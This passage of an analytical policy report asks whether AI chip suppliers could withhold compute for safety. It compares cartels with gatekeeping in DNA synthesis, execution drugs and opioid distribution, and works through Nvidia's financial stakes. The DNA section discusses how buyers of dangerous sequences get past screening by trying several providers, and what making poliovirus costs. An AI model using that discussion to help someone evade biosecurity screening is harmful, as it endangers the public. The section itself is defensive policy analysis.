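Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company and the world's largest producer, was more restrained. In August 2025 it cut its planned production for 2026 by about 10%, equal to about 5% of world mine supply, because it did not think demand justified more. *Kazatomprom to lower uranium production in 2026* (World Nuclear News, 2025) shows that this was a cut to an earlier plan. *Mid-year updates from major uranium producers* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that actual production in the first half of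 2026 was 9% higher than a year before.

Kazatomprom also sells uranium directly to Yellow Cake. Yellow Cake's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes an agreement that lets the company buy up to $100 million worth a year until the end of 2027. Kazatomprom earns money from these sales and may benefit again if Yellow Cake's stockpile keeps prices high.

Utilities could draw on their own uranium stocks. Mines met 90% of utilities' needs in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Markets*, and the rest came from secondary sources, including these stocks. Similarly, frontier developers would still have the chips in their data centres if suppliers stopped selling new ones.

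The funds have no agreement with miners to enforce, but they depend on investors' enthusiasm. Sprott's trust pays for uranium by issuing new units. If it issued them for less than the value of the uranium behind them, existing investors would lose out. On Sprott's figures for 27 November 2026, the units traded 16% below that value. Since June, the number of units had not changed and the trust had added only 250,000 pounds of uranium, compared with about 6.7 million in the first half of the year.

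### Would AI chips suit a stockpile?

The next table compares the four cases with AI accelerators on the conditions that seem to matter most.

| Good | Does it keep? | Substitutes | New supply | Means of punishing cheats | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds under De Beers | Yes | Laboratory-grown stones, but only later | New mines, over years | Threat to flood the market | Producing states were partners or suppliers |
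| DRAM | Poorly | Few | New factories, over years | Price cuts, guided by shared sales data | Prosecuted the cartel |
| Quebec maple syrup | Yes | Cheaper maple-flavoured syrups | More taps, over a few years | Legal action over quotas | Backs quotas by law |
| Uranium in funds | Yes | None for existing reactors | New or expanded mines, over years | None, as there is no agreement | No backing for the funds |
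| AI accelerators | Poorly | Cloud companies' own chips, better algorithms | New factories, over years; new designs sooner | Smaller allocations for some buyers | Enforces export controls |

A diamond or a pound of uranium does the same job after ten years in storage. An AI chip can still do the same calculations, but newer chips do more of them for the same money. If performance per dollar rises by a fraction g each year, a chip stored for t years is worth this share of its original price when buyers can freely choose new ones:

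V = 1 ÷ (1 + g)^t

Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar spent rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. After two years in storage, a chip would therefore be worth:

1 ÷ 1.49² ≈ 0.45

A chip that cost $30,000 would compete with new chips that offered the same performance for about $13,500. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, 36% to 66%, gives a remaining value of 54% to 36%.

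At the central estimate, a chip loses about 3.3% of its value in the first month. Sprott's trust paid $9.0 million for six months' storage of uranium worth $6.9 billion, or about 0.26% of the uranium's value a year. At these rates, a chip would lose more value in its first month than Sprott would pay to store uranium of the same value for ten years.

If Nvidia held ten months of its data-centre sales in stock, roughly the size of De Beers's stockpile relative to the diamond market, those chips would sell for about $360 billion at the rate of the October 2026 quarter. Two years later they would be worth about $160 billion. Nvidia's reserved capacity avoids some of this loss because memory that nobody has made yet can't become obsolete, but Nvidia still has to pay when the purchases fall due.

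Stored chips would lose value less smoothly than this. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then rose quickly as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Old chips can also hold their price in a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the price of an H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and rental prices for that generation have since risen.

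But a shortage also makes it more expensive to leave chips unused. At $3 an hour, an H100 rented all year brings in about $26,000 before electricity and other costs, which is roughly the chip's estimated price in 2025. A supplier with a stockpile would lose money in a glut, as newer chips reduced the value of its stock, and would give up rental income in a shortage.

Substitutes also limit what stockpiling can achieve, since Google and Amazon could use their own chips while Nvidia's sat in storage. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. These estimates favor Google and Amazon because they count what the two companies pay to have their chips made, not what they would charge a customer.

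De Beers was able to limit the supply of diamonds for decades before sales outside its control undermined those limits, because new mines were rare and it could often sign up their owners. Chip suppliers would probably have much less time, because Google's TPUs are already on sale.

Punishing cheats may be harder still. Nvidia could move a disloyal cloud company to the back of the queue, but Google would have less to fear from that. Members of a safety pact couldn't threaten to flood the market as De Beers did, because that would release the chips they meant to withhold. TSMC or ASML could instead refuse to supply a company that broke the pact, which wouldn't add to the supply of compute. But they would need to agree to give up that business, and a rival such as Samsung, which also makes advanced processors, could take some of TSMC's.

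Government support can make up for some of these weaknesses. Quebec can enforce quotas on thousands of farmers who would each gain by producing more. De Beers also relied on states, and large numbers of diamonds began to bypass its sales channel when the Soviet government fell. Export controls already bind rival chip suppliers to common limits, though not for AI safety.

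## How has withholding supply worked where the aim was safety or conscience?

Some suppliers have turned customers away to prevent harm or because they objected to how the goods would be used. DNA manufacturers check orders for dangerous sequences, and drug companies have tried to keep their products out of executions. American drug wholesalers had a legal duty to stop suspicious opioid orders, but shipped enormous quantities anyway. Unlike the diamond and memory cartels, none of these suppliers withheld goods to raise prices.

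### Kraakman's conditions

A gatekeeper is a private party that can prevent someone else's misconduct by refusing goods or services. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such parties liable for misconduct they neither commit nor mainly profit from. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud were among his examples. He set out four conditions for success:

1. The misconduct is serious, and penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
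2. Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can reliably prevent it, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Whether a refusal prevents wrongdoing depends on the wrongdoer's alternatives. For example, a company that wants to publish false accounts needs an auditor's signature, but if one auditor refuses, it can look for a more obliging one. The refusal prevents the fraud only if the other auditors would refuse too.

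Kraakman wrote about legal duties, but his conditions also help to judge voluntary refusals. Some gatekeepers who have little to gain from preventing harm will not pay to look for it unless the law makes them.

### DNA synthesis

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that build it to match a digital sequence. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from scratch this way for $300,000. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Someone trying to start a pandemic might not fear prison, and no punishment could undo the harm, so there is a strong case for stopping the order.

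Many of the larger manufacturers of synthetic DNA belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders and customers. They compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, estimates that members hold about 80% of the world market, so about one order in five probably goes unscreened. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, January 2026) gives the same estimate.

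There are about 200 providers of gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States, while four firms hold much of the bulk market. The 80% figure is not a share of companies, so if the large firms refuse a buyer, that buyer still has many small ones to try.

Screening costs little. Free software can check the sequences, and most of the expense comes from checking customers. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Manufacturers and scientists told Hovde and colleagues that the largest burden was uncertainty about how much screening was enough.

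But the benefits of screening go almost entirely to people outside the company. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and without good records it would be hard to trace one to the DNA's manufacturer. A company that skips screening therefore saves money at little apparent risk to itself. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) describes a collective action problem in which less scrupulous firms undercut responsible ones on price and speed.

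Jason Gammack makes the same complaint from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. His company screens orders, which delays some and occasionally means turning away revenue, while a competitor that doesn't screen may win the business. This is leakage again, although here the few dangerous orders matter more than the lost sales.

Tests suggest that membership of the consortium is little guarantee of effective screening. In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders that screening should have stopped. An opinion article in DC Journal reports that 36 of 38 providers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. This implies that 24 of the 25 non-members also shipped them, so members did barely better. The researchers, quoted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, concluded that nearly all screening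 practices in use at the time had failed.

That result is three years old, and companies may have improved their screening since. IFP also cites a 2025 study in which many providers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other experts disputed its methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies, developed with industry and governments, support the general conclusion.

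### How much coverage is enough?

Screening can still work even if one supplier doesn't screen. IFP compares it to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. But IFP's model of a determined buyer suggests that screening achieves almost nothing at low coverage and improves rapidly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers take part. IFP recommends coverage of at least 80%.

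A simpler calculation shows how much depends on what happens after a refusal. Let s be the share of providers that screen and e the chance that a provider that screens will catch a dangerous order. If a buyer who can't tell which providers screen tries up to n of them in turn, the chance that at least one ships the order is:

P = 1 − (s × e)^n

The next table assumes that e is 90%. The last column assumes that the first provider to catch the order reports the buyer, and that the authorities prevent any further attempt.

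| Providers that screen | Buyer succeeds at the first attempt | Buyer succeeds within three attempts | Buyer succeeds if the first refusal leads to a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 99% | 82% |
| 60% | 46% | 84% | 46% |
| 80% | 28% | 63% | 28% |

At 80% screening coverage, a buyer who can keep trying still succeeds more often than not. If providers report as well as refuse, that chance falls by more than half. But neither refusal nor reporting helps if the buyer knows which providers don't screen, so IFP opposes public lists of the providers that do.

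Chip suppliers could use reporting but could hardly rely on secrecy, because few companies sell advanced accelerators and a frontier developer would know which of them had refused its order. Secrecy might work better among smaller cloud companies, where a customer could not easily tell which ones checked.

### From voluntary screening to law

The companies that screen have asked for regulation, since a common rule would stop competitors from undercutting them. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), dated 3 June and carried by the trade publication Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Signatories included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

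The United States has so far acted on DNA screening mainly through its research budget. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. When the policy is fully in force in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Government scientists will test the suppliers, and buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

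The policy still doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, regardless of who funds the purchase. Neither that bill nor a similar House bill had passed by mid-November. California has considered its own law, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have moved towards mandatory screening.

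A large customer can influence suppliers that its government doesn't regulate. IFP spoke to a German manufacturer that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. Hyperscalers could put similar pressure on smaller cloud companies that want their business.

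The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. The manufacturer can't inspect what customers make on them, just as Nvidia can't see what its customers run on chips they own. The policy therefore requires the machines to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An AI chip that needed a licence to run would work in much the same way.

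Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new laboratory techniques and AI are weakening current screening. They write for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, and are prepared to give screening lower priority if it becomes less reliable than they had hoped.

### Execution drugs

Drug companies that refused to supply drugs for executions faced a more powerful buyer. Lundbeck, a Danish company, made pentobarbital, a sedative that American states had begun to use for lethal injections. In 2011 it began to review every order before a specialist pharmacy shipped the drug, and it refused orders from prisons in states that carried out executions. Other buyers had to sign a promise not to resell the drug.

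Pfizer introduced similar limits in 2016 on seven drugs, including the sedative midazolam and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. It restricted sales to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers that agreed not to resell the drugs to prisons for executions. Like Lundbeck, Pfizer did this without reducing the supply to hospitals.

The drug shortage had little immediate effect on the number of executions nationwide. States executed 43 people in each of 2011 and 2012. The number fell to 20 in 2016, but juries were also imposing fewer death sentences, so the shortage explains only part of the decline.

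In some states the shortage mattered more. South Carolina and Louisiana went well over a decade without an execution because they couldn't obtain drugs, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*. Ohio's governor cited problems with pharmaceutical suppliers when he postponed five executions from 2025 to 2028, according to iNFOnews' *A look at the status of US executions in 2025* (2025).

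Other states found new sources. Texas turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and kept the pharmacies' names secret. South Carolina obtained pentobarbital again in 2023, a few months after passing a law that hid its suppliers' identities. Secrecy protects suppliers from public pressure and prevents manufacturers from finding out who is breaking their terms.

States also changed their methods. In 2025 South Carolina used a firing squad and Louisiana executed a prisoner with nitrogen gas. Idaho made the firing squad its main method in July 2026, after spending almost $1 million on a new execution chamber.

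The United States executed 47 people in 2025, 19 of them in Florida, according to Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026). The national total was nearly twice that of 2024 and the highest since 2009. The left-wing World Socialist Web Site (2026) reports that 39 of the executions were by lethal injection and five by nitrogen.

The Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2026* (2026) records another 39 executions by 19 November, all by injection. Twelve used only pentobarbital, the drug Lundbeck had tried to withhold 15 years earlier. Seven began with midazolam, which was on Pfizer's list. The remaining 20, all in Florida, began with etomidate, an anaesthetic that neither company had restricted.

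Refusal failed partly because the amounts involved were small. Texas carried out nine executions in that period, so a single pharmacy could have supplied all the pentobarbital it needed, even if almost every other supplier in the country refused.

The law also favoured the buyer. Executions were legal, so no public authority backed Lundbeck and Pfizer when they tried to stop other companies from supplying the drugs. In April 2026 the Justice Department called on the federal prison service to return to pentobarbital, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2026). An AI company that refused to supply a military customer might be in a similar position.

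In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Alabama's protocol for execution by nitrogen, an alternative to lethal injection, was unconstitutional and barred the state from using it on Jeffery Lee. Alabama still executed him by lethal injection in September.

### Opioid wholesalers

Pharmacies in the United States get most of their medicines from a few wholesalers, the three largest being McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora). The law required them to refuse shipments to pharmacies that placed suspicious orders for opioids, as the Ohio Attorney General explained when announcing a settlement with them. Of the three cases, this one looks the most favourable to gatekeeping, because pharmacies could not easily do without a wholesaler and wholesalers could see unusually large orders in their own sales records.

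Federal records that became public during litigation show that companies distributed about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the United States from 2006 to 2012. Wholesalers sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills over two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. That was more than 11,000 pills per resident per year, though some customers came from elsewhere.

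Wholesalers had little financial reason to refuse suspicious opioid orders. They earned money on what they shipped, so a pharmacy placing suspiciously large orders was a very good customer. If they refused its opioid orders, they risked losing the rest of its business to a competitor. The penalties were small by comparison. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 over failures to report suspicious orders, then $150 million in 2017 over similar failures.

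In 2021 the three companies agreed to pay almost $21 billion to settle claims by state and local governments that they had ignored suspicious shipments, according to Fortune (2021). Johnson & Johnson, which had made opioids, agreed to pay another $5 billion. By then, opioids had been blamed for more than 500,000 deaths. The wholesalers still disputed the allegations.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Distributors Approve Opioid Settlement Agreement* lists the three distributors' final shares of the settlement as up to $7.4 billion for McKesson, $6.1 billion for AmerisourceBergen and $6.0 billion for Cardinal. The $19.5 billion total is payable over 18 years, or about $1.1 billion a year for the three companies combined.

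The settlement also changed how the wholesalers must handle orders. Each wholesaler used to see only its own shipments, so a pharmacy could make its purchases look smaller by dividing them among several wholesalers. The companies must now pool their data in an independent clearinghouse that state regulators can also use. According to the Florida Attorney General, they must also use data to detect suspicious orders, cut off offending pharmacies and report them to the states. Sales staff may no longer influence decisions about which orders are suspicious.

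A similar clearinghouse could help cloud companies detect a training run split among them. It might also ease the antitrust concern that Egan and Heim raised, since the wholesalers share data under court orders and through an independent body.

Even effective limits on pills could not end opioid misuse. As prescription opioids became harder to obtain, some users switched to heroin, which licensed wholesalers did not supply.

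### When refusal worked

The table compares the three cases on the conditions that differed most.

| | DNA synthesis | Execution drugs | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did suppliers want to refuse? | Many did, but screening loses sales | Large manufacturers did | Large pharmacies were valuable customers |
| Could suppliers detect misuse? | Often, though tests found serious failures | Not easily once the drugs had been resold | Yes, from the size of the orders |
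| Could buyers go elsewhere? | Yes, to firms that screen badly or not at all | Yes, to small pharmacies or other methods | Pharmacies could change wholesaler; users could turn to heroin |
| Which side did the law take? | Increasingly the gatekeepers' | The buyers' | The gatekeepers', but with weak enforcement |

Refusing to supply execution drugs was most effective in states that couldn't or wouldn't replace them. In South Carolina and Louisiana it delayed executions for more than a decade without any law behind it. For someone who wants to slow AI development, a delay of that length would be a great success, even if the restriction eventually failed.

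A frontier developer would probably find it harder to switch suppliers than a prison does. It needs tens of thousands of accelerators, and more as its models grow, so a few small suppliers could not meet its demand. Someone who only wants to run a stolen model on eight chips is in much the same position as Texas, which needed only nine doses.

But in the opioid case, wholesalers could easily see which pharmacies were buying too much, and kept supplying them because they were profitable. A chip supplier would see a frontier developer's orders just as clearly, and would have a similar reason not to question them.

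Laws helped most when they applied to every supplier and gave the authorities a way to check compliance. The American DNA policy will have tests and penalties, but it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. The opioid rules covered the whole industry for years before the three largest wholesalers faced a penalty that reflected the harm.

Liability also came late and depended on shipment records that linked particular companies to particular pharmacies. A manufacturer of untraceable DNA has much less to fear from a lawsuit. The same might be true of a chip supplier if investigators could not establish whose chips had trained a dangerous model. Compensation paid after a catastrophe would also do little for the people killed.

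## Where do suppliers' interests part from safety?

Some kinds of restraint cost a chip supplier far more than others. In a shortage, a supplier can turn away one dangerous buyer at almost no cost, because someone else will buy the chips. If it ships fewer chips overall, it loses the profit on every chip it doesn't sell. Nvidia could lose more than that, because it has also invested in its customers and guaranteed some of their leases.

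### Refusing a buyer and cutting output

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Tom's Hardware gives the company's overall gross margin as 74.8%. If Nvidia had shipped 10% less at the same prices, it would have given up this much gross profit:

0.10 × $107.6 billion × 0.748 ≈ $8.0 billion

In the July quarter, when Nvidia reported a margin of 75.0%, the same cut would have cost about $6.7 billion, a fifth more than three months earlier. Nvidia has also committed to buy $390 billion of supply, and the cost would be higher if it had to pay for parts it no longer needed. It might recover some of the loss by raising prices, but not quickly, because it is honouring the prices on orders it has already accepted.

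Refusing a single buyer would cost a supplier much less than restricting sales to all buyers. Nvidia's Colette Kress said in August that AI laboratories would provide about a quarter of the company's business the next year. According to Fortune, she called Nvidia's platform "fungible and durable", meaning other customers could use the equipment if a partner changed its plans.

Judging by its forecasts, Nvidia can fill about 87.5% of next year's demand. Suppose customers want 100 units, including 25 for the laboratories, and Nvidia has 87.5 to sell. If it refuses a developer that wants 5 units, the other customers still want 95, so it sells everything. If it refuses every laboratory, the other customers want only 75, and 12.5 units (a seventh of the supply) go unsold. The next table applies these proportions to the October quarter's sales.

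| What Nvidia does | Share of chips it doesn't sell | Gross profit lost per quarter | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses one developer with 5% of demand, in the shortage | None | About zero | Unchanged |
| Refuses the same developer once supply matches demand | 5% | $4.0 billion | Falls by up to 5% |
| Refuses every AI laboratory, in the shortage | 14% | $11.5 billion | Falls by up to 14% |
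| Ships 10% less | 10% | $8.0 billion | Falls by up to 10% |

Refusing to sell to a customer reduces total compute only if the chips go unsold, in which case the supplier loses the profit on them. Nvidia therefore can't slow AI development through its choice of customers without giving up profit.

These figures may overstate the real queue, since customers may ask for more than they need. A developer that Nvidia refused could also rent the same chips from a cloud company further down the queue. The shortage will end at some point, though not for at least another year or two according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom*. Once it ends, even a single refusal would cost Nvidia about 75 cents for every dollar of lost sales.

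### Nvidia's stake in growth

By the end of October 2026, Nvidia had guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) breaks this down into $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, $9.5 billion for power and systems, and $3.5 billion for neoclouds' sites and buildings.

OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment on the Ohio campus in exchange for the guarantee, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Mint reports that the project will use 1.5 million Nvidia processors and that Nvidia expects several rounds of upgrades. The research firm Bernstein, cited by Mint, estimates that equipping a one-gigawatt site with about half a million chips costs $47 billion, two-fifths of it for the chips. On those figures, the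 first set of chips for Ohio would be worth about $56 billion.

Refusing to sell chips to OpenAI would therefore be a bigger financial risk for Nvidia than refusing a customer whose rent it hadn't guaranteed. In a shortage Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else, but it would still be bound by the guarantee. If OpenAI couldn't run its business without new chips and stopped paying rent, Nvidia might have to cover the loss that its refusal had caused.

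That danger is still some way off. Each Ohio guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for service, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), an independent newsletter article based on company filings. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which begins on 31 January 2028. Even then, Nvidia pays only if the tenant defaults and doesn't fix the default within the time the lease allows, and it can check the claim before paying. By 17 November 2026, Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees.

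Nvidia has other ties to its customers' growth:

| Tie | Size | How a slowdown could cost Nvidia money |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | Up to $118 billion | A tenant or partner defaults |
| Agreements with neoclouds | $32 billion | The neocloud can't rent out its chips at the agreed price |
| Stakes in other companies | $72.5 billion in April 2026 | The stakes lose value |
| Supply commitments | $390 billion | Nvidia must buy parts it can't use |

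Nvidia has invested in the AI laboratory Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Mint reports that it owns 11% of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud (a cloud company focused on AI). Nvidia is also working with six Wall Street firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and may guarantee part of the equipment's value. Hindustan Times reports that this support could cost Nvidia up to $125 billion, on top of the sums in the table.

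Nvidia offers this support partly because its largest customers are designing their own chips. According to Mint, a custom chip costs a hyperscaler between a fifth and a third as much as one of Nvidia's. Bloomberg Intelligence expects custom chips to grow from about 40% of the market for AI processors in 2026 to about 50% by 2030. The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's estimated 86% share of accelerators, unless the 86% excludes chips that companies build for themselves. Smaller customers that don't design their own chips are valuable to Nvidia, but many can't borrow cheaply without its help.

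If demand fell, Nvidia could lose sales, see its investments shrink and owe money on its guarantees at the same time. Hindustan Times compares Nvidia's position with that of Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent heavily to its customers during the dot-com boom. Lucent cut its workforce to about a third of its original size and merged with a French rival in 2006. Nvidia is much stronger, with $43.8 billion of free cash flow in the October quarter alone. It could afford a modest slowdown, but would lose money in several ways.

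In November Kress tightened the terms of Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds, though she presented the change as a clarification of existing contracts. The commitments now take effect only if the neocloud has found its own financing and the chips are running. If a customer misses its deadlines, she said, "Our guarantee doesn't exist anymore". Nvidia could add safety conditions to the same contracts, and a neocloud that needed the money would find it hard to refuse them. The terms reported so far deal only with finance and construction.

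### Huang's answer to calls for a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Jensen Huang rejected the idea in several public appearances within a week.

On 14 September, President Trump called Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and argued that slowing AI could give China an advantage. Huang told him he was right and that they would not let it happen, according to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*. But Huang also praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic and warned publicly about AI. He thought laboratories could slow or pause their own work without waiting for the government if they lost control of it.

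The next day Amodei repeated his call at a conference in San Francisco, where Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can". Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes the exchange from the *Guardian*. Later that week an interviewer asked Huang whether AI development needed to slow down. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* quotes his reply: "We should go as fast as we can irrespective of anybody else." He added that companies should never ship unsafe products.

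Huang also put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, sees Huang's phrase "as fast as we can" as the opposite of his earlier advice to pause. But the two statements are consistent if Huang means that each company should judge only its own readiness. On that view, a chip supplier has no reason to restrain its customers.

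His exception for unsafe products doesn't do much to change this, because an accelerator can work perfectly and still be used to train a dangerous model. Nvidia could meet a high standard of product safety without asking what its customers were doing with its chips.

### Nvidia and the export rules

Nvidia has opposed several government limits on its sales. In January 2025 its vice-president for government affairs called a Biden administration rule on worldwide chip exports "misguided". That May, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that US controls on chips for China had been "a failure", because they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own. This argument has some force, since a country that can make good accelerators no longer depends on American permission. It also supports selling more chips, which Nvidia would want to do anyway.

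When the US government let Nvidia resume sales of advanced chips to China, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of "incredible national security implications", according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). His warning is more credible because he was criticising Nvidia, which has invested in Anthropic. But Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips.

Nvidia's contacts with officials have also drawn scrutiny. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that had leased Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of the chips after June 2024. According to a *New York Times* report relayed in Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026), the Commerce Department halted an investigation into Megaspeed and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's representatives contacted Commerce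 officials. This doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the transfer, and the Commerce Department later restricted exports to Megaspeed anyway.

### Safety as a pretext

A hyperscaler may have a reason unrelated to safety for refusing compute. Google trains its Gemini models, rents chips to other developers and has sold some to Anthropic, in which it has invested. Amazon supplies and funds Anthropic, while Microsoft supplies and partly owns OpenAI. Each could claim that a competing laboratory was unsafe and refuse it chips in order to weaken it, a practice known in competition law as foreclosure.

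A supplier gives up little revenue by refusing to serve a rival during a shortage. Suppose a cloud company rents 10,000 accelerators to a rival at $3 an hour each, which brings in about $263 million a year. If other customers are waiting, it can rent the chips to them at the same price, and it gains even if the rival's delay is worth only $1 million to its own AI business. If nobody else wants the chips, the delay has to be worth nearly the whole $263 million, because the company saves only electricity and other running costs.

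An honest refusal to sell chips on safety grounds looks the same from outside as a self-interested one and costs the supplier just as little. Regulators would learn more from a refusal that cost the supplier money, for example if the supplier applied the same test to its own laboratory or left the refused chips unused. They could also check whether the supplier served other customers that had the same safety weaknesses.

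A hyperscaler has some commercial reasons to be fair. Many of its cloud customers compete with it in other markets, and they might leave if they thought it would use its data centres against them. A laboratory that it refused to serve could also take its business to another cloud company.

Suppliers may also be too lenient with developers they partly own, and this bias may be harder to notice than bias against rivals. A cloud company that refuses to serve such a developer loses rental income and reduces the value of its stake, so it may overlook risks that it would cite against a rival. Nvidia has the same conflict of interest with the laboratories it has invested in.

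In June 2025 Huang accused Anthropic's Amodei of using safety as a pretext, saying "he believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" (Fortune, 2025). Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Huang has since suggested that warnings about AI and cyberattacks also serve as a sales pitch, according to Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*. A warning can help a company's sales and still be true, so a commercial motive does little to show that the warning is false.

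Huang's alternative is to develop AI in the open, which also suits Nvidia. Mint reports that Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a platform for open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Nvidia hopes such models will create more AI companies that don't depend on the hyperscalers. More outsiders can examine an open model for faults, but once a dangerous user has downloaded the weights, no supplier can take them back. Nvidia's commercial interest in open models therefore conflicts with the aim of keeping powerful AI from such users.

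### Memory makers and TSMC

Memory makers and TSMC sell to chip designers, so they know little about the people who use AI. A memory maker worried about one laboratory could only refuse to sell to the designer that supplies that laboratory, which would also cut off many harmless users.

Memory makers and TSMC may have a cheaper way to reduce total compute than Nvidia does. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also sell ordinary memory for computers and phones at high prices. If one of them moved some production from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory, it would lose only the difference in profit between the two. TSMC could similarly make more phone processors and fewer accelerators. Nvidia has few comparable alternatives, since nearly all its revenue comes from data centres.

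But long-term contracts limit how quickly these companies could switch, and Nvidia is paying them to do the reverse. Kress has promised to put "suppliers first" when allocating Nvidia's money, and said Nvidia could help them expand with advance payments or other financing. A memory maker that switched would also lose sales to its two competitors, both of which could sell more to Nvidia.

### When restraint would pay

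A disaster could cost a supplier far more than a lost sale. Victims might sue, customers might leave and governments might impose much stricter limits than the company would have chosen. A company that cares only about profit should therefore give up some sales if doing so makes such a disaster less likely.

Suppose people blamed Nvidia for a disaster and the company lost $2.5 trillion of its value, about half of what it was worth in September 2026. Shipping 10% less for a year would cost about $32 billion in gross profit at the October rate. It would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the disaster by:

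$32 billion ÷ $2,500 billion ≈ 1.3 percentage points

If a 10% cut shrank every training run by 10%, and compute per run kept growing fourfold a year, developers would fall only about four weeks behind. Leakage would shorten the delay.

Refusing one suspicious order makes far more financial sense. An order for $100 million of chips brings in about $75 million of gross profit. Even if nobody else bought the chips, refusing the order would pay if it had more than a 1 in 33,000 chance of preventing the disaster. In a shortage, the supplier could sell the chips to another buyer, so an even smaller chance could be enough.

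These calculations probably overstate Nvidia's incentive to restrain itself. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so the company has no financial reason to count harm beyond that point. If investigators couldn't trace the chips, Nvidia might escape liability altogether. Even if Nvidia restrained itself, it could still suffer from new laws after someone caused a disaster with Google's chips.

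Reputation and politics can still affect Nvidia quickly. Its shares fell more than 14% early on 12 November 2026, when Huang resigned after an apology for infidelity and reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. They soon recovered part of the loss. Investors were worried about losing Huang, so the fall is weak evidence of how they would react to a safety failure. The location checks Nvidia announced later that month are better evidence of political influence, because the company introduced them while Congress was still working on a bill to require something similar.

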